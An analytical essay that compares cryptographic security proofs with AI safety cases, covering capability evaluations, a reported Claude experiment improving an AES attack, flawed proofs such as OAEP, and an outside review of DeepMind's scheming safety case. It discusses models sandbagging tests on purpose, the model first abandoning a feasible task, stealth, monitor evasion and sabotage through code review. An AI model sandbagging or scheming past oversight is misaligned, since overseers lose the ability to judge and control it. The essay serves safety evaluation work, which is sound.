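The incentive problem that Koblitz and Menezes describe applies here too. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the developer can reply that the model still can't carry out the threat, choose a harder proxy and make the same argument again. This may be justified, but it gives an outsider little reason to spend three months trying to get the model to pass. A tester inside the company who succeeds may delay a product. A developer could improve the incentives by stating in advance what it will do if the model passes, and by paying testers for passes.

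The two claims meet Naor's requirement to different degrees. Anyone with access can easily refute the measured failure, since a single successful run is enough and a computer can grade it. The implication claim is much harder to refute, because a critic would need a system that fails the proxy but can carry out the threat, and would have to demonstrate the latter without causing the harm.

A cryptographer picks factoring as a reference task because of its long record of failed attempts, while an evaluator picks a hacking puzzle because it's safe and easy to grade. So the evaluator's reduction can only show that the dangerous task is at least as hard as a few weeks of testing have shown the puzzle to be.

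For the same reason, a proxy that nearly restates the threat is acceptable in a safety case, though it would be a fault in a security proof. If evaluators could safely test the threat itself, the implication claim would be trivially true, and they would only have to worry about how well they ran the test.

### How Claude first failed to improve the attack on AES

An Anthropic experiment from July 2026 shows how little a first failure can mean. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against AES with some of its ten rounds removed. The first runs produced nothing. Claude wrote that there was nothing easy to find because AES is the most-studied block cipher in existence, and it suggested a different target.

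An evaluator could easily have recorded this failure as inability, because the model had given a good reason for believing the task impossible. It cited cryptographers' record of failed attacks, which apparently discouraged it from trying an attack itself.

The researcher instead told Claude that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. Claude rewrote its agents' instructions to tell them to look for new ideas, and they found some useful ones for six rounds. The researcher then asked for seven. Over the next few days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained any cryptography. One asked for new attacks instead of simple ones, one told Claude not to switch to another cipher, and one explained that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

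About three days later, Claude had the central idea. The best earlier attacks of this kind compare the cipher's behaviour with a huge table prepared in advance. At one stage, the attacker doesn't know a certain value, so has to look up all 256 possibilities. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same whatever the unknown value is, so one lookup is enough.

To see why this works in a simpler case, suppose someone adds the same unknown number to each entry in the list 5, 9, 14. The entries change, but the differences between consecutive entries are still 4 and 5. A table of differences therefore lets us recognise the list without guessing what was added.

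Claude's fingerprint takes longer to compute than the old one, but other savings made up for much of the extra time. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one counts. By then, Claude had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments), at a cost of roughly $100,000.

As cryptanalysis, this result is modest. It improves on work from 2013 by a constant factor, but the attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. It does not affect the full cipher. The attack on HAWK was much more important, partly because anyone can run it and see that it recovers a key.

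The AES result, though, is at least as instructive for evaluators. If evaluators had seen 300 failures with the original instructions, the 3/n rule would have put the success rate at no more than 1%. That would have been correct for those instructions, but more trials with the same poor set-up would not have shown what happened after a few sentences of encouragement.

The budget also matters, because an evaluation that stopped after $1,000 of computation would have missed the attack even with the right messages, unless it was very lucky. In the HAWK work, two copies of the model investigated the crucial idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other made it work. If only the first had been running, Anthropic might have recorded another failure.

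Evaluators could respond by publishing what they tried and how much effort they spent, as CIRG asks AI companies to do. They could also test their methods on a case with a known answer. For instance, a colleague could train a model to hide an ability unless the user types a password, and the evaluators could try to recover the ability without the password. If they can't, their failure to find a dangerous ability in a new model shouldn't reassure anyone.

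### Failing on purpose

Claude's early failures on AES look like a lack of effort, since a little encouragement changed them. A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because it has worked out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, and then encouragement might not help.

Cryptographers don't have quite this problem, because a number can't deliberately look hard to factor. But they do have to allow for people who find an attack and keep it secret. A public record of failed attacks covers only people who would have announced a success. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses in the affected algorithms over "recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. For part of that time, the published evidence made those algorithms look safer than a few people knew them to be.

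Hidden ability is a bigger problem with a model, because the only evidence of what the model can do comes from its own performance. If one codebreaker hides a break, independent teams can still find it, but teams evaluating a model all test the same model, which may hide its ability from all of them. Further training on the proxy can help because it rewards success, but there is nothing to reward if the model never shows the ability during training. Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as a model solving difficult puzzles but missing easy ones of the same type.

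### Attackers that exist but that nobody can find

Even if the model is honest and the team works hard, it is still unclear which attackers the claim should cover. Some possible prompt might let the model pass the test, even if no one will ever think of it. Cryptographers have argued about a similar case involving HMAC, a widely used method for computing authentication tags with a hash function.

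The argument was about Bellare's 2006 proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. A hash function such as MD5 processes a message one block at a time, using a compression function to mix each block into a running value of c bits. Bellare proved that NMAC is secure if no fast program can distinguish the compression function with a secret key from a random function.

Ignoring small factors, an attacker that sees tags on q messages of at most n blocks each has an advantage of at most about q² × n × δ, where δ is the best advantage that any very fast program has in telling the compression function from a random one. The obvious program guesses keys and has time to try about n of the 2ᶜ possible ones, so δ is about n/2ᶜ, and the bound guarantees nothing once q reaches about 2^(c/2)/n. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, that limit is 2⁴⁴ messages with MD5, where c is 128, and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1, where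 c is 160.

Koblitz and Menezes objected that better programs exist, although nobody can find them. Such programs exist because, for any fixed input, about half the possible keys make the first output bit a 1, but almost certainly not exactly half. Similarly, the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, or half a percent of the tosses. With 2¹²⁸ keys, the typical imbalance is around 2⁻⁶⁴.

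Two programs could each look only at that bit. One answers "compression function" when the bit is 1, and the other does so when it's 0. One of them is right slightly more often than chance, with an advantage of around 2⁻⁶⁴, while guessing keys achieves only 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Somebody would have to go through roughly 2¹²⁸ keys to learn which program has the advantage.

If such programs count, δ is about 2^(−c/2), and the guarantee runs out when q² × n reaches 2^(c/2). The limit falls from 2⁴⁴ messages to 2²² (about four million) for MD5, and from 2⁶⁰ to 2³⁰ for SHA-1. Such programs must count, because one step of the proof uses the pair of messages best for the attacker without giving a way to find it. The program that the reduction builds may therefore be one that nobody can find, and the theorem applies only if the compression function resists such programs.

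Bellare, Katz and Lindell objected to calling this a "flaw". In an email that Koblitz and Menezes quote, Bellare replied that proofs with concrete numbers inevitably count every program that exists, and that he hadn't expected any reader not to know this. Many theorists think counting every program is also the safer choice, because a scheme that resists even the attack programs nobody can find will resist all the others.

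Koblitz and Menezes answer that counting more attackers strengthens the assumption as well as the conclusion, because the assumption now has to hold against unfindable programs too. They conclude that the resulting theorem is neither better nor worse than the original. Their logic is clearly right, and nothing in Bellare's reply contradicts it. The theorem is correct, but a user can't combine its conclusion about all attackers, including unfindable ones, with an estimate of hardness that considers only findable ones.

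The same rule applies to prompts. If an attacker would use a prompt p to carry out a threat, the wrapper has to include p, so evaluators need to see the model fail the proxy with p. If the safety case covers every prompt that exists, they need to see failures with all of them, including those that nobody could find.

The claim that no prompt can get a model to output the solution to a given hacking puzzle is false for almost any model that can copy text, because some possible prompt contains the solution and an instruction to repeat it. This is true however harmless the model is.

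A useful claim has to exclude some prompts, and the fairest way to choose them is by how hard they are to find. The messages in the AES experiment took no effort or expertise to find, so any serious claim should cover them. A claim can exclude a prompt that walks the model through every step of an attack, because its author could probably carry out the attack without the model. Between the two are prompts that somebody could find with a large automated search, and the developer has to state how large a search the claim covers.

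That budget should account for many attackers, not just one. After release, thousands of people may look for prompts, and anyone who finds a good one can post it online for the rest. In the hash example, nobody will find the missing fact, because nobody can check 2¹²⁸ keys. But a prompt that nobody can find now may be public a month later.

The evaluators probably can't search as hard as all those people together, so they have to extrapolate, perhaps by doubling their effort several times and seeing whether the score keeps rising. If it stops, that is some, though not very strong, evidence that more effort wouldn't help. On seven-round AES, for example, the score would have stayed at zero for about three days.

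## Errors in accepted arguments, and what outside checking finds

Most of the proofs discussed so far were correct, and the problems came from what they assumed or left out. But published security proofs are also quite often wrong, and the errors sometimes go unnoticed for years.

The best-known case is OAEP, the padding scheme that RSA's owners adopted after Bleichenbacher's attack. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994, and most cryptographers believed it had been proved secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. In such an attack, the attacker tries to read one target ciphertext and can have any other ciphertext decrypted, before and after seeing the target. The proof contained an error that, according to Koblitz and Menezes, went unnoticed for seven years.

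### The missing step in OAEP

Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* explains that the gap was an unproved implication. Bellare and Rogaway correctly proved that OAEP has plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside. They then claimed, without proof, that any scheme with this property resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. Decrypting a message that the attacker already knows gives nothing away, but the property does not rule out an attacker building a new ciphertext from the target without knowing the new message.

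OAEP encrypts in three steps, using two hash functions, G and H. Masking one string with another means flipping the first string's bits wherever the second has a 1.

1. Add some zeros to the message, pick a random string r, and mask the padded message with G(r). Call the result s.
2. Mask r with H(s). Call the result t.
3. Apply RSA, or another trapdoor permutation, to s and t together.

The receiver reverses the steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. In a tiny example, padding turns the message 10 into 1000. If r is 01 and G(01) is 0110, then s is 1110. If H(1110) is 11, then t is 10.

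Suppose an attacker can alter s and t inside the ciphertext. The attacker flips the second bit of s, which makes it 1010. If H(1010) is 00, the attacker also changes t to 01, so that the receiver still recovers 01 as r. The receiver unmasks 1010 with 0110 and gets 1100. The two zeros are in place, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns the message 11. The attacker flips the second bit of that message back and gets the original message, 10.

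The proof failed because its simulation answered decryption requests by searching through the hashes that the attacker had requested. The original sender, not the attacker, had computed G(01), so the simulation would have rejected a ciphertext that a real receiver accepts.

RSA is not known to let anyone alter s and t in this way, but some other trapdoor permutation might. Shoup proved a separation showing that no black-box proof could work for every trapdoor permutation. The argument users had relied on was wrong, but OAEP with RSA turned out to be secure anyway (in the random oracle model), "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Shoup sketched a proof for exponent 3, and others soon proved it for every exponent. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) also proved the general scheme secure under a stronger assumption about the permutation. But the reduction for arbitrary exponents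 is so loose that it guarantees little at the key sizes people were using.

### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major cases, seven of which they trace to Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences.

| Subject | Proof published | Flaw explained |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2002 |
| Coron's limit on the tightness of proofs for full-domain hash | 2002 | 2012 |
| Identity-based encryption (a name or email address serves as the public key) | 2003 | 2005 |
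| GCM, which encrypts and detects tampering | 2004 | 2012 |
| HMQV, a key-agreement protocol | 2005 | 2007 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC, two kinds of authentication tag | 2005–06 | 2016 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| XLS, which extends a cipher to messages of awkward length | 2007 | 2014 |
| Tweakable encryption (the cipher takes an extra public input) | 2007 | 2015 |
| The equivalence of random oracles and ideal ciphers | 2008 | 2011 |

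Shoup's result circulated before the 2002 journal version. Six of the ten errors lasted seven years or more. Coron's error differs from the others because he had argued that no tight proof was possible, so his mistake made full-domain hash look worse than it may be.

Standards bodies don't reliably catch such errors either. OCB2, another scheme that encrypts and detects tampering, appeared in 2004 with a security proof. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009, and in 2018 researchers found practical attacks on it.

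Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of further cases, but they were collecting failures. They don't say how many proofs have held up, so we can't estimate from their lists what share of proofs are wrong.

They blame the way the field publishes. Academics need many papers to advance their own careers and their students', and most papers go to conferences with strict deadlines, so both authors and reviewers rush. The proof is usually in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read, and nobody gains prestige for checking it. The number of papers posted to the field's main online archive also grew from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

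In their 2006 paper on triple encryption, whose own proof is in the table, Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

An error in a proof can turn out to mean any of four things:

1. The result is true, and someone repairs the proof or finds another, perhaps after a small change to the scheme. This happened with EMAC.
2. Only a weaker result is true, with a stronger assumption or a larger tightness gap. CBC-MAC's repaired proof has looser bounds.
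3. Nobody finds a satisfactory proof, but a convincing informal argument rules out the same attacks.
4. The theorem is false, and a realistic attack exists. XLS turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it.

As with large tightness gaps, Koblitz and Menezes want people to assume the worst until someone shows otherwise.

One case of the fourth kind involves RSA signatures. Someone who receives many signatures from one signer can save time by checking them as a batch. With exponent 3, the recipient multiplies the signatures together, cubes the result, and compares it with the product of the message hashes. A published proof that this was safe relied on the unstated assumption that all the messages were different.

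In the earlier example with N = 55, "Pay Ann 10" had hash 8 and signature 2, and "Pay Eve 900" had hash 14. An attacker can get Eve's message accepted without a valid signature by multiplying Ann's signature by 14, which gives 28, and adding three copies of "Pay Eve 900", each with the "signature" 1. The batch passes because the cube of 28 and the product of the hashes, 8 × 14 × 14 × 14, are both 21,952.

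### "Proof" or "argument"?

Some cryptographers think such errors call for more rigour, and others think the field expects too much of proofs. The dispute began when Koblitz and Menezes, in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently misleads readers. They would rather call a claimed proof an "argument", partly because few people will keep looking for holes in a scheme that has already been "proved" secure.

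In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong". Cryptographers face opponents who act after the design is finished and look for whatever the designer didn't expect. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide, but a rigorous inference holds whatever the opponent does.

His best example is the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers believe such proofs exist for hard problems because they can derive their existence from a much simpler assumption, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people's first guess is that such proofs could not exist.

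The exchange turned bitter in 2007, when Koblitz took the criticism to a general mathematical audience in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, granted that the earlier papers contained some valid points but accused this article of belittling a whole field. In the comments on that post, Boaz Barak defended formal definitions, arguing that they let people build on one another's work. He wrote that no scheme was perfect when first suggested, and that definitions guided the repairs. Another commenter pointed out that side channels may break schemes with or without proofs, but that a proof at least protects against more direct attacks.

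Both sides cite HMQV, Krawczyk's variant of an older key-agreement protocol called MQV. Krawczyk wanted a version with a proof, and he left out a check on public keys that the proof didn't seem to need. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and that attack worked on some versions of HMQV. Koblitz and Menezes see this as a case of a designer removing a real safeguard because of a proof. Barak replied that HMQV is at least as fast as MQV, so it made no sense to prefer the protocol that nobody had analysed. Both points seem fair, but Menezes found the flaws within two years, and he could do so because Krawczyk had written the proof down.

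Goldreich agrees with Koblitz and Menezes on more than their tone suggests. Like them, he dislikes the phrase "provable security", since "provable" adds nothing to a claim that someone has established. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force authors to be precise, and that they rule out whole categories of attack so that testers can concentrate on the rest. They add that an obstacle in a proof can reveal a weak point in the design.

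Goldreich says that Koblitz and Menezes trust an expert's intuition over a proof when the two conflict, and he calls this extremely dangerous. Intuition has a mixed record. People who felt that RSA with OAEP was safe were right even though the proof was wrong, but untutored intuition about zero-knowledge proofs is wrong. A written proof has the clear advantage that a critic can point to the faulty line, as Shoup did with OAEP, which isn't possible with a feeling that a scheme looks solid.

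### What a machine can check

If people won't read long proofs carefully, a computer can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks computer checking suits AI especially well. A language model may write nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A checker would have rejected the OAEP proof that was missing a step.

Early results from automated proving were less impressive than they sounded. In 2006 researchers reported that a program had reconstructed the proof for full-domain hash. Koblitz compared the two versions and found that the program's version left out the simulation of the forger's requests, which is the central part of the original. The program's version took 14,800 lines of code to formalise the sort of intuitive argument that most theorists would call merely heuristic.

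Later work was more substantial. Researchers produced a partly automated, machine-checked proof for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS. The proof covered connections in which both parties already share a secret key. In March 2019, Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, attacked exactly this kind of connection. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and each of their computers can both open connections and answer them:

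1. Alice's computer sends Bob a request to connect. The attacker intercepts it and sends it back to Alice.
2. Alice's computer sees a request made with the shared key. Only Bob is supposed to have that key, so it takes the request to be his and answers.
3. The attacker returns this answer to Alice as if it came from Bob.

The attacker has now connected Alice to herself without learning the key, and she believes she is talking to Bob. If she tries to send Bob the only backup of a file, the backup never leaves her computer.

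Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, and traced it to a gap in the assumptions behind existing proofs. Koblitz and Menezes note that both an automated analysis and a handwritten one had this gap. In a mailing list message titled *selfie attack*, Kobeissi (2019) wrote that it was unsurprising that the verification projects had missed the attack, because they had been looking for other, more damaging ones. UMBC's *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* (2021) describes how researchers later found the same attack with a formal tool and verified two fixes. Such tools can find the attack, but only if someone models the relevant situation.

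Kleppmann expects AI to make formal proofs of software much cheaper, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project in which people wrote one program that generates the specification for every task, and machines checked all the results. Theorem Labs reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying by hand.

Experts still have to read the theorem's statement, because a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem's limits matter to the user. Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof guarantees nothing for a company that uses the library in a multi-threaded product or gives it larger inputs. It also doesn't rule out a program leaking a password without crashing.

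The statement being proved can even be empty. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) describes a colleague who wanted to verify an operating system and had written a formula meant to express that the system leaked no information. Lipton showed that the formula was true of every function, so a proof of it would have passed a machine check even if the system leaked everything.

### An outside review of DeepMind's argument

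No machine can check a claim such as "a model would need great stealth to do serious damage", because its terms have no formal definition. Human reviewers have to judge it, and one team has published a detailed attempt to do so.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the whole group. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft. The reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people defending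 their own work.

By their account, DeepMind reasoned as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth equal to that of the best humans.
2. It also needs basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows relevant facts about itself and its deployment and can use them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on proxy tasks for stealth and on proxy tasks for situational awareness.
4. So it lacks at least one of the two abilities, and can't cause the harm.

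If the harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind argued that the model lacked both, so if one ability turned out to be unnecessary, the lack of the other would still support the conclusion.

The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. They suggested, for example, that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions happened to contain the information it needed. Showing that the model lacks both abilities requires a weaker assumption, that the harm requires at least one of them. But it relies more on the tests, because a fault in either set would break the argument. DeepMind had reported poor results on both sets, so it could have offered both versions of the argument. Neither version helps if the model failed on purpose, since that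 would undermine both sets of tests.

### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

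Both were accidents, and whether they refute DeepMind's safety case depends on which of its claims is tested. The safety case diagram rests partly on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm", which the CrowdStrike outage plainly contradicts. The diagram's main claim is also broad, covering any severe harm by a misaligned model, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind intended this.

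The text of the safety case argues only about scheming, and accidents are much weaker evidence against that argument. They show that a disastrous change can pass a company's checks, so a saboteur could in principle submit the same change. But companies release enormous numbers of updates, and occasionally a disastrous one gets through by chance. A saboteur has to find such a change on purpose, without raising suspicion in earlier attempts. Even if there is a harmful update that reviewers would approve, a model of modest ability may not be able to find it, just as an attack on a hash function can exist without anyone being able to find it. So the accidents are a reason to doubt that the required stealth is as high as "top human", but they don't show how much lower it is.

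Another problem with the Knight Capital case is that the company lost less than half the amount the reviewers counted as severe harm. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses.

A better example, which DeepMind mentions only in an appendix, is the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. His actions were deliberate and concealed, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader was unusually good at hiding things, but it would then need a way to measure stealth other than by who succeeds in hiding things.

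Even a perfect counterexample about stealth would not refute DeepMind's second argument, which concerns situational awareness. The reviewers challenged that argument separately, finding that the research DeepMind cited shows that situational awareness matters for safety, but not that severe harm requires any particular level of it.

### Grading the evidence

The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the broad claims that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

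One reason is that the tests overlapped. DeepMind had eleven tasks for situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tasks gave meaningful support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. In a third stealth task, the model succeeded in swaying people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

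DeepMind had also mostly tested the model by itself. In use, the model might have memory, tools and internal documents, which could give it some of the awareness it lacked in the tests. This is the wrapper problem again, and it seems to be the reviewers' strongest point.

Another of their objections is weaker. They say a model might fail a stealth task because it plans badly, so the failure is little evidence about its stealth. That matters for DeepMind's argument as written, which concludes that the model lacks stealth. But one can argue that a model is unable to carry out sabotage without knowing why it failed the test. If real sabotage requires at least as much planning as the test, a model that plans too badly for the test also plans too badly for the sabotage.

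The reviewers add that makers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system from the outside. By the 3/n rule, showing a probability that low would take three billion independent trials with no passes.

### Listed weaknesses

The reviewers compiled 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already published. DeepMind had warned, for instance, that a model might act too fast for human overseers, that the human baselines were few and noisy, and that the tasks might be too hard or too specific. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests. They said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

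Publishing a defeater doesn't remove it. DeepMind judged that its argument would hold in the near future despite the ten defeaters, but it didn't estimate how likely each was or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, so they faulted it for lacking, among other things, a log of hazards and a target for acceptable risk. That is harsh if the argument was meant as research. A company that published only "we judge the risk to be low" would have given the reviewers almost nothing to criticise, but it would have deserved less trust.

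### How a mistake comes to light

In cryptography, nobody needs to weigh expert opinions about whether a scheme is safe once somebody has demonstrated an attack, such as a batch that passes the check with a forged message in it, or OpenSSL connecting Alice to herself. Even when there is no attack, as with OAEP, a critic can identify a step in the proof that doesn't follow, and anyone can check it.

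The DeepMind review ended in verdicts such as "weak confirmation", which DeepMind could reasonably dispute. The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found grading useful as a discipline, but not the grades themselves. The review took four person-months, and it is still unknown whether DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro was false.

The review also came late, eleven months after an argument that DeepMind had meant to cover the model and its immediate successors for about four months. A cipher may be in use for decades, so an error found after seven years is still worth correcting, but by then a company will have replaced an AI model many times. Careful readers may also become harder to find. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI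 can now generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them, while companies are under pressure to decide faster.

Directly refuting DeepMind's claim about stealth would require letting a model cause severe harm, but a company could run a harmless version of the test. It could ask programmers of ordinary skill, or models that failed DeepMind's stealth tasks, to try to get a harmless but forbidden change through its normal code review. If they often succeeded, it would be hard to argue that sabotage at that company requires the stealth of the best humans. DeepMind might answer that reviewers look harder at changes that could do real damage. The experiment would also take far more work than checking a forged signature, but it would test deliberate concealment against a real company's oversight, which the CrowdStrike accident did not.
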